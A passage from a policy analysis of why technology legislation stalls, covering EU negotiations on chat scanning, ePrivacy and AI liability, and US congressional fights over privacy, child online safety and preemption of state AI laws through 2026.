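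Searching a large number of messages also produces many false alerts, even when the error rate is low. Suppose a service checks a billion images a day, of which 1,000 show abuse, and its software wrongly flags one innocent image in 10,000. It would flag about 100,000 innocent images a day, so at least 99% of its alerts would be false. Software that matches copies of known images makes far fewer mistakes than software designed to detect new ones. The privacy case against searches is therefore weakest for known images on unencrypted services, and Parliament is willing to allow those searches. There is also a serious child-protection case for going further, because a search for known images can't find a child whose abuse has only just begun.

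### When the temporary law expired

The Commission proposed extending the temporary law again, to April 2028, because the permanent one would not be ready. The same dispute arose over the extension. In March 2026 Parliament voted by a majority of one to reject the automated assessment of unknown private photos, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the proposal. The talks failed, and the exemption lapsed on April 3. Manaud reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* that Cyprus, which held the presidency, warned of a legal vacuum that would make it harder to rescue victims.

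A fixed expiry date had failed to produce a deal because it put pressure on only one side. Members of Parliament who disliked scanning preferred letting the law lapse to accepting the Council's text.

The Council revived the law by changing the procedure. It adopted a formal position on July 2, according to Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse*, and Parliament voted a week later at second reading. At that stage, opponents needed an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes, to reject or amend the text, so every absence and abstention helped the Council. They still won an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted communications, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) reported that by July 26 the law was in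 effect again until April 2028. It had been out of force for more than three months.

On the permanent law, the Council and Parliament have partly switched positions. The Council, which spent three years trying to agree on mandatory scanning, now wants to delete the detection orders and let companies scan voluntarily. Parliament wants to keep mandatory orders but limit them as narrowly as possible. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that negotiators at the sixth trilogue, on September 29, 2026, agreed on the tasks of a new EU center against child abuse but not on private messages. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026) welcomed the failure of what he called a "dirty deal" to legalize mass scanning permanently.

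Ireland, the current chair, hoped to finish on December 8. It had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but the negotiators for the other political groups rejected them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) cites a German diplomatic report that Ireland was considering approaching the groups' leaders instead. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that the courts would strike down any text that permits mass surveillance.

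Ireland's chance to take credit for a deal ends with its presidency on December 31, but Parliament's negotiators can stay in their posts until 2029. Extending the temporary law to 2028 also removed the most urgent reason for its supporters to compromise.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and legislators mostly set it aside while they negotiated the AI Act.

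Work on the AI Liability Directive continued after the 2024 election. The Commission sent legislators an updated version in July, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and Parliament published an additional impact assessment in September. A new Commission took office on December 1 and announced on February 11, 2025 that it would withdraw the directive. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes its reason, "No foreseeable agreement". Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position by then, so they had not formally disagreed.

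*The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, by the law firm Reed Smith, accepts the Commission's reason and argues that existing liability law is enough because the EU's updated product liability rules now cover software. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file in Parliament, said the Commission was "actively choosing legal uncertainty", according to SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*. The previous Commission had been updating the text only seven months earlier, which suggests that the new Commission's priorities mattered more than the prospects of a deal.

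The European Commission's formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), has 32 entries, 19 of which date from before the 2019 election. When a new Commission reviews the proposals it has inherited, it can withdraw even those that have survived two elections.

### Rotation or disagreement

| | ePrivacy Regulation | Child sexual abuse regulation | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
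| Proposed | January 2017 | May 2022 | September 2022 |
| Time to Parliament's position | 9 months | 18 months | None adopted |
| Time to the Council's position | 49 months | 42 months | None adopted |
| Presidency that obtained it | Ninth | Eighth | None |
| Presidencies in total | 18 | 10 so far | 7 |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in 2025 | In negotiation | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Parliament was much faster than the Council on the first two files, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the Council's rotating presidency. Parliament usually keeps one lead negotiator on a file for a whole term, but it also needs only a simple majority to set its position, while the Council needs 15 of 27 governments representing 65% of the population.

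Who opposed each draft is more informative, and for ePrivacy the pattern doesn't fit a delay caused by a stable blocking minority. Such a minority would have been roughly the same governments under every presidency, enough to block a draft but too few to pass one. Agence Europe's *Member States do not agree on ePrivacy Regulation* reports that 14 governments opposed the Finnish text in November 2019 and 9 supported it. DMA's *ePrivacy*, from a marketing industry body, calls the opponents a blocking minority, but they were half of the 28 members. Fifteen months later only Germany and Austria abstained, according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch reproduced, so most of the 2019 opponents had changed their vote once the text changed.

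Opponents of mandatory scanning for child sexual abuse material blocked agreement under several presidencies. Blocking it took countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and opponents usually could not reach that without Germany, which has nearly a fifth. Denmark's presidency failed to win a majority for mandatory scanning in October, but won one in November after making scanning voluntary. Because the presidency had not changed, this suggests that the new text made the difference.

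Poland had offered voluntary scanning only months before and failed, so the content of the text can't be the whole explanation. By November, supporters of mandatory scanning had seen another attempt collapse, and the temporary law was due to expire in four months. Denmark had also been on their side, which may have made the concession easier to accept than when Poland, an opponent of scanning, proposed it. If so, it did matter which country held the presidency, and rotation may even have helped by bringing in a government that the majority trusted.

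Rotation probably delayed ePrivacy somewhat. Austria gave up on reaching an agreement during its term, and Croatia and Germany moved the text in opposite directions before Portugal restored parts of earlier drafts. But only 15 months passed between the refusal of the Finnish text and the final mandate, and the pandemic and the court's new judgments fell in the same period. Even if rotation caused that whole delay, it would account for less than a third of the 49 months. Rotation also can't explain the long deadlock with Parliament over data retention.

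The Commission proposed a separate directive on the criminal law of child sexual abuse in February 2024, and negotiators reached a deal in June 2026, under the fifth Council presidency to handle it. The directive creates new technology-related offenses and gives prosecutors more time to bring charges, according to a European Parliament press release on the agreement. It went through the same changes of presidency as the scanning proposal did over that period, but it did not require governments to choose between scanning and encryption. The comparison isn't exact, since governments generally find it easier to agree on punishing abusers than on searching everyone's messages. But that difference is a reason to think that disagreement was the main cause of the scanning proposal's delay.

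A better test would use each government's position on every draft and the dates of all working party meetings. If rotation causes the delays, progress should slow after each handover even when no government has changed its position, and new chairs should reopen points that their predecessors had settled. If the cause is disagreement between governments, the same points should stay open across handovers, and agreement should come only when the text or a government's position changes. Leaked diplomatic reports contain some of this information for the scanning proposal. If Ireland doesn't get a deal, Lithuania will take over on January 1, 2027, with the same Council mandate and the same negotiators in Parliament. Its first months will show whether the chapters already agreed remain so.

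## Online safety and privacy bills at the end of a US Congress

A US bill that has not passed expires when its Congress ends in January, while an EU proposal can continue after an election. Between 2020 and 2024, several technology bills with support from both parties were still pending in the last weeks of a Congress. Their best chance of passing by then was to be added to a must-pass bill, and only some became law.

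### The AI law inside the 2020 defense act

The National AI Initiative Act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but it put no duties on private companies. Over five years it authorized about $4.8 billion for AI research at the National Science Foundation, $1.15 billion at the Department of Energy and $390 million at NIST, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020).

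The senior Democrat and senior Republican on the House Science Committee introduced the bill together in March 2020. A Democratic member then added it to the defense bill in committee (House Science Committee Republicans, 2020). The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent in July, according to CRA's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020), so supporters had about five months to persuade the Senate's negotiators. The final text kept the funding and most of the content.

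President Trump vetoed the defense act, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021 (Inside Global Tech, 2021), two days before that Congress ended.

Trump had in effect tried to attach a second technology measure, the repeal of Section 230, to the same must-pass bill. Repeal would have changed the legal position of every site that hosts users' posts, and CRA judged that neither chamber wanted to do it in the defense act. The AI measure had no organized opponents and had been negotiated for months, so attaching it to a must-pass bill was enough to get it passed. Congressional leaders didn't want the Section 230 repeal in the bill, and even Trump's veto didn't get it added.

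### What the 2022 spending package left out

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited companies to collecting the personal data they needed, let people see, correct and delete their data, and displaced most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. No congressional committee had sent a comprehensive privacy bill to the floor before, according to Brookings' *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022).

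The bill was a "three corners" deal. The senior members of both parties on the House committee and the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee had agreed on it, but the Senate committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, had not. She had already said in June that it had "major enforcement holes" and that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer would not bring it up, according to IAPP's *Cantwell's opposition stymies federal privacy law prospects* (2022).

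The bill also faced opposition in the House. Curi reported in *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* that the subcommittee chair hoped for a floor vote within a week, but that California members wanted more changes. California has one of the strongest state privacy laws, which the bill would have weakened. According to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*, ten state attorneys general asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Nearly 50 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi in support of the bill, arguing that some compromise was necessary. Pelosi, a Californian, said on September 1 that the bill did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and she never scheduled a vote.

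By December 2022, an IAPP director thought the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would get a symbolic House vote at most, barring "miraculous inclusion" in a spending bill, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA and a "coordinated effort" not to mention the elephant* (2022). The bill was not included in a spending bill and did not get a House vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected American Data Privacy and Protection Act including cybersecurity measures* dates its introduction to June 21, 2022, and its end to January 3, 2023.

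Those 28 weeks were a short time for a bill of this size, but lack of time may not fully explain its failure, since the next attempt had more time and also failed. In April 2024 Cantwell, whose lack of support had been an obstacle to the earlier bill, agreed with the Republican chair of the House committee on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. A subcommittee approved it in May. House Republican leaders, whose support the bill also needed, then objected, and the full committee canceled its vote in June, with six months of the Congress left.

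Two antitrust bills on technology platforms had been ready for a floor vote for much longer. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, and the Open App Markets Act would have made Apple and Google allow rival app stores. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both by early February 2022, with votes from both parties, but Schumer did not hold a floor vote on either.

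CCIA (2022), a trade association for several of the largest platforms, said the sponsors of the first bill never had the 60 votes they needed, but the sponsors insisted they did. CCIA had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody can check either claim without a vote. A leader may keep a bill off the floor because they dislike it or because they want to spare colleagues a vote they would lose.

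Negotiators released the $1.7 trillion spending package at 1:30 a.m. on December 20, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *The omnibus drops* (2022). The package left out the antitrust bills, the general privacy bill, and two narrower bills on children's privacy and safety. Bloomberg Government's *Outlook for Big Tech Bills Dims as Omnibus Excludes Key Measures* (2022) noted that many had once considered children's privacy the most widely supported of the proposals to rein in large technology companies.

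The package did include several other technology measures:

- The No TikTok on Government Devices Act banned the app from federal employees' work devices.
- The INFORM Consumers Act required online marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers with many sales. Amazon and eBay had accepted it after its sponsors narrowed it.
- One antitrust measure raised the fees companies pay when they report very large mergers. Another made it harder for defendants to move state antitrust suits to a different court.
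- The Children and Media Research Advancement Act funded research on how technology affects children.

Most of these measures required little of the large platforms, and none required them to redesign their products. The TikTok ban had passed the Senate without objection a week earlier, and the House had passed the two antitrust measures in September. That fits Reynolds and Hanson's finding that leaders prefer to attach measures members already know. But familiarity can't fully explain the pattern, because members also knew the excluded bills well. For children, Congress funded research but left out the rules, which were the part companies and civil liberties groups were fighting over.

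### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) was one of the two children's bills excluded in 2022. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps, in designing their features, to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and sexual exploitation.

Supporters argue that platforms choose the features that keep children online and often know what those features do to them. They favor a general duty because they think a ban on particular features would soon be out of date. Opponents answer that a company can't know which lawful posts will make a teenager depressed, so it would hide anything that might lead to a lawsuit. In 2022, more than 90 human rights and LGBTQ groups opposed the bill, according to The Nexus of Privacy. Many feared that conservative state officials would use it against material about gender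 and sexuality.

KOSA may have benefited from being left out of the 2022 package. In February 2024 its sponsors changed the bill so that only the Federal Trade Commission, and not state attorneys general, could enforce the duty of care. Several large LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition. In July the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill that combined KOSA with new privacy rules for children and teenagers.

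The House was harder to satisfy because some Republicans had the opposite fear, that federal regulators would suppress conservative speech. A House committee approved a version with a narrower duty in September. In November, *Legislation Most Likely To Pass In Lame Duck Session* (Mangas, Bass and Frelinghuysen, 2024) listed the Senate package as possible but unlikely. It reported that Speaker Mike Johnson supported the idea but thought the wording would have harmful side effects.

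On December 7 the Senate sponsors published a rewrite they had negotiated with Elon Musk's company X. It barred regulators from using the duty of care to punish viewpoints, and it limited the rules on depression and anxiety to diagnosable conditions linked to compulsive use. Musk endorsed it, but Johnson still wouldn't hold a vote. He said the free speech problems remained and that he wanted to work on the bill with the incoming Republican majority.

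Johnson had a fair reason to want more time, because the bill was rewritten four weeks before the deadline, but 23 months later the House has still not accepted the duty of care. In December 2025 a House subcommittee voted 13 to 10 to approve a version without it. Democrats objected that this version would also override stronger state laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The full committee combined it with other bills into the KIDS Act, which it approved on a party-line vote in March.

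In June 2026 the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, reached a compromise that let states pass stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the compromise also added privacy rules for minors and a federal registry of data brokers. The House passed the package by 267 votes to 117 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, with 11 votes to spare.

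The KIDS Act requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against specific harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, rather than imposing a duty of care. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argues that this would help companies defend themselves in court against claims that they should have designed safer products. The bill didn't satisfy civil liberties groups either. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney (2026) says it would control Americans' browsing and private messages. The foundation also predicts that platforms would demand proof of age from everyone, because they would have to find out which users are minors.

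Before the House vote, KOSA sponsor Richard Blumenthal called the revised House text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee advanced three other child-safety bills that day (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

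Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent just before the election recess, and Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of both chambers call the duty of care a red line, and that Representative Erin Houchin wanted to add a minimum age for social media to any final package. She knew of no negotiations on that during the recess, which may mean that lawmakers disagreed about more than details.

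### Why the Take It Down Act recovered

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it without objection on December 3.

Congressional leaders put the Take It Down Act into the spending deal they released in December 2024. Elon Musk attacked the deal for its length and cost, and President-elect Trump demanded a change to the federal debt limit. The deal collapsed within a day or so. Congress then passed a much shorter bill that kept the government open but left out the Take It Down Act, which lapsed in January.

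Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025 with little change. The Senate passed it again on February 13, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on April 28. Trump signed it on May 19, 136 days after the new Congress began.

The bill had failed because the package containing it failed. Nobody with the power to stop the bill had objected to its content, so its supporters didn't have to renegotiate it. The election had also strengthened their position, because Cruz now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for the bill. Large technology companies supported it as well.

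Digital rights groups warned that the bill's 48-hour limit would lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking, and that people could send false complaints to remove material they disliked. These objections were reasonable, but the groups had no ally leading a committee or chamber.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on the same subject, helps to separate these explanations. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. According to Mangas and colleagues, the Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, more than four months before it passed the Take It Down Act. It lapsed, and the Senate passed it again in January 2026. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the House had still not taken it up by mid-November. Unanimous Senate support and a sympathetic subject were therefore not enough to get the lapsed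 bill through Congress quickly. The Take It Down Act also had White House support and House leaders willing to hold a vote. But the comparison can't show how much the White House contributed, because the Take It Down Act creates a crime, while the DEFIANCE Act would create a right to sue.

### The attempt to write the AI Safety Institute into law

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 to test advanced AI models and develop guidelines for them. Companies took part voluntarily. Because no statute required the institute to exist, a later administration could close it or change its purpose.

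In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to give the institute a legal basis, and a House committee did the same in September. More than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asked Congress to pass the legislation by the end of the year. Schumer was trying to assemble a package of AI bills for the lame-duck session, and Mangas and colleagues thought it might pass. The package never reached a vote, the defense act did not include the institute, and the bills lapsed.

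The argument that the calendar was the cause is strongest in this case. The Senate had five weeks, and Schumer wanted to spend them confirming as many of 25 pending judges as possible before Republicans took over. The bills were also late for the defense act. The House had passed its version of that act in June, three months before its institute bill cleared committee. By contrast, supporters of the National AI Initiative Act had secured it a place in the House defense bill by July 2020.

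By December the institute also faced more political opposition. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and many of them associated the institute with it. Cruz, who was about to take over the Commerce Committee, had attacked the administration's AI safety policies as a route to heavy regulation. Like any party about to gain power, Republicans could expect a better result by waiting. In June 2025, without needing a vote in Congress, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more emphasis on competitiveness and national security.

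Like the 2020 act, the institute bills involved NIST, relied on voluntary cooperation and had sponsors from both parties. If work on them had started earlier, the institute might have been included in the defense bill before the election made it a partisan question. No leader is on record as rejecting the 2024 bills outright, so it is unclear whether lack of time or opposition mattered more.

### Shortage of time or opposition from leaders

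The table sets out the main bills. Control of the floor refers to the majority party in each chamber.

| Bill | What it covered | Main opponents | Control of the floor | Must-pass vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | AI research and voluntary standards | None organized | Democratic House, Republican Senate | Defense act | Passed intact |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Most companies' use of personal data | Cantwell, Pelosi, California officials | Democrats in both | None | Replaced by a 2024 bill that also failed |
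| Platform antitrust bills, 2022 | Largest platforms and app stores | Large technology companies, some senators | Democrats in both | None | Lapsed |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Design of platforms that minors use | Johnson, free speech groups, technology industry | Republican House, Democratic Senate | None | Lapsed, reintroduced and still pending |
| AI Safety Institute bills, 2024 | Voluntary testing of AI models | Republican critics of Biden's AI policy | Republican House, Democratic Senate | None | Lapsed |
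| Take It Down Act, 2024–2025 | Intimate images published without consent | Digital rights groups | Republican House and Democratic Senate, then Republicans in both | Spending deal that collapsed | Postponed by five months, then passed intact |

Leaders more likely opposed a bill if they had objected to it before the last weeks of the Congress and it stalled again in the next one. Inferring their opposition from the fact that they didn't bring the bill up would be circular.

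By both measures, leaders blocked the privacy bill and KOSA. Cantwell and Pelosi publicly objected to the privacy bill months before it lapsed, and Johnson had publicly objected to KOSA by the start of the 2024 lame-duck session. Both proposals stalled again in later Congresses. Leaders probably blocked the antitrust bills too, since those bills waited about 11 months without a vote and got no further when sponsors tried again in 2023. Only the Take It Down Act clearly failed because time ran out, and it became law within months. The institute bills could have failed for either reason.

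Opposition from people who control the agenda therefore better explains most of these failures. The decisive opponent isn't always a chamber's leader; Cantwell, for example, was a committee chair. A leader's refusal may also reflect what other members want. Pelosi was speaking for a large group of Californians in her own party, and the same would be true of Schumer's refusal if he really lacked 60 votes for the antitrust bill.

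An objection is also harder to overcome when little time is left. Paul voted against KOSA in July 2024 as well, but Schumer spent several days of floor time on the bill and it passed easily. In the fall of 2026, Paul's objection was enough to stop a quick vote, because overriding him would have taken days that the Senate's leaders had not set aside. They could have made time earlier. When a Congress has only weeks left, even leaders who support a bill may decide not to spend days on it.

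Congress is making such choices again in the current lame-duck session. On November 25, it had three weeks left and government funding was its top priority, according to Hagen (2026) in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck*. The online safety measure documented as part of a must-pass bill is narrower than KOSA. It comes from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, and would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Mollenkamp reports that senators included it in a package of amendments to their defense bill. Durbin, who retires in January, has urged Congress to pass the defense bill before the session ends. The House would have to accept the provision in the final text.

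## The attempts to block state AI laws through Congress, 2025–2026

In the dispute over state AI laws, supporters of regulation needed Congress to do nothing, whereas supporters of the privacy and online safety bills had needed it to act before its term ended. States have passed hundreds of AI laws in recent years, including safety laws for advanced models in California and New York, while Congress has passed no general rules. Since 2025, technology companies and Republican leaders have tried to override the state laws through federal preemption. Each time a deadline passed without agreement, the state laws remained in place.

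### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

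Republicans chose this bill because they could pass it without Democrats. Congress considered it under reconciliation, a budget procedure that senators can't filibuster, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But senators can challenge any part of a reconciliation bill that has little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband networks. This weakened the measure before the full Senate voted on it, because a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

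Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted some laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and images. A day later she withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators objected to overriding states on child safety and copyright, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

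Opposition to the provision was weaker than the vote suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters expected to lose and had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Several Republican leaders kept looking for another bill to attach it to.

### The second attempt, in the defense act

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the House was "looking at" putting preemption into the annual defense act. Pluribus News reported that Trump called for a federal standard the same week. Congressional leaders hoped to finish the act's text before Thanksgiving on November 27, so supporters had about ten days to write a provision and persuade both parties to accept it.

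Supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes this time, because senators can filibuster the defense act and Republicans held only 53 seats, short of the 60 votes required to end debate. Brian Schatz, a senior Democrat on technology policy, called preemption "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Republican-led states also objected, according to *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025). The article also quotes James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, who said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice".

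By December 2, Scalise was saying that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated this as a defeat for a coalition of technology companies and the White House's AI chief, who had backed them. Congress passed the defense act later that month without preemption.

### Why neither bill could carry it

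A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but any senator can propose amendments before the final vote. Opponents of the moratorium could therefore force a separate vote on it, and Republicans could reject it without endangering the tax cuts. Republican leaders also had no votes to spare for defending a disputed addition to the bill. The Senate passed the budget bill hours later by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

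Provisions in the defense act are better protected at the final stage, because both chambers usually vote on a negotiated text that members can't easily change. But preemption needed support from both parties to get into that text. Familiarity usually helps a measure get into a package, but it didn't help this one, because senators had just rejected a version of it almost unanimously.

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill helps mainly when the measure's opponents would rather accept it than lose the bill. Unlike the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, preemption had opponents in both parties who were willing to fight. Party leaders wanted the tax cuts and the defense act more than they wanted preemption, so they dropped it from both bills.

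Deadlines in Congress favor whichever side can accept existing law. That helped technology companies when the Kids Online Safety Act lapsed in January 2025, and it helped supporters of state regulation later that year. But the advantage is temporary. Supporters of preemption need to succeed only once, and they can try again each year when Congress takes up the defense act and government funding.

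### An order instead of a law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, nine days after Scalise's remark. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the order relies on federal funding and lawsuits. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some broadband funding from those states, according to DC Journal. It also tells other agencies to consider a similar condition for their own grants. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted to remove this kind of funding pressure from the budget bill.

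The order also led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, and a court blocked Colorado's AI law. The administration also put direct pressure on Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

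The order gave the industry some of what it wanted without a vote in Congress. But lawsuits deal with one state at a time, and a later president can revoke the order, so companies that wanted one lasting national rule still needed Congress. In May 2026, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) still described the federal preemption strategy as incomplete.

### The case for one national standard and the case for state laws

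A developer usually trains one model and offers it in every state, so a large state's rules on training or testing models in effect apply nationwide, although people elsewhere had no vote on them. If several states write different rules, the developer has to meet all of them, which is harder for small companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who worries that a "patchwork" of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium also argued that the US needed it to keep pace with China.

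Supporters of state action answer that Congress has had years to write rules and hasn't. States can try different approaches, and Congress can later copy those that work. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator in New York, told Pluribus News that states could be "idea beds" for a federal law. A state legislature can also respond to a new harm in its next session, while a weak federal standard could block better state rules for years.

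The patchwork argument is strongest for rules on developing models, because a company can't easily train a different model for each state. It is weaker for rules on how a local employer or police force uses AI, since those users mostly operate under one state's laws. The argument also supports a federal standard, which the 2025 moratorium didn't contain. Its ten-year ban would have ended the patchwork by leaving most of these questions unregulated.

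Supporters of a federal standard also disagree about how strict it should be. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who favors some preemption, says in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) that there is no agreement on that level. A federal minimum that states could exceed would protect the public better if the federal rules proved weak, but companies would still face the differing requirements they want to escape.

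### The federal proposals of 2026

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It covered preemption, children's safety, copyright and companies' liability, and the administration wanted Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer, a law firm. Blackburn released a 291-page draft of her own.

The law firm Morgan Lewis warned that Democrats who expected to win at least one chamber might prefer to negotiate after the midterms. The firm thought narrower agreements were possible on subjects such as child safety, but expected strong resistance to a broad override of state AI laws.

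On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that made larger concessions. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also put existing federal AI programs into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

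With the three-year limit, the ban would lapse unless Congress renewed it, so the industry would have to win a second vote to keep states from regulating again. The EU's temporary law on scanning messages lapsed in this way. Three years is still a long time in AI, and states might need another year or two after the ban ended to write new laws.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require the largest AI developers to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with stricter duties for bigger companies. Its sponsors also wanted uniform national rules rather than rules that vary by state.

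| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal rules offered in exchange | Intended vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Budget bill | Weakened in the Senate |
| Last Senate version, June 2025 | Five years, with exemptions, for states seeking broadband money | None | Budget bill | Removed 99–1 |
| Second attempt, November 2025 | Not settled | None settled | Defense act | Left out |
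| White House framework, March 2026 | Broad preemption | Measures on children's safety, copyright and other subjects | None | No law so far |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | National framework for AI | None | Still a draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | National standards in place of differing state rules | Audits, incident reports and risk plans | None | Lapses on January 3, 2027, unless enacted |

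Supporters of preemption were therefore offering much more by the summer of 2026 than they had a year earlier, probably partly because the two failures had shown that Congress wouldn't preempt state laws in exchange for nothing. But Congress soon left for its August recess, and the FRONTIER Act had little chance of getting through committee and both chambers before the election.

### September 2026

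Warnings about advanced AI grew louder in September, and members of Congress responded with bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared one requiring a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none had a date for a vote.

Shutt (2026) reported in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* that Congress had come back only for a short session and planned to be away again until mid-November. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The request put their position on record before the election, but a few extra weeks would have helped only if members had agreed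 on a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no such consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

Talks between senators of both parties had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The only AI measure with a plausible chance before November was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States, 2026, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*). Those who demanded a delay to the recess were therefore treating the problem as a lack of time when it was disagreement.

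### What the midterms changed

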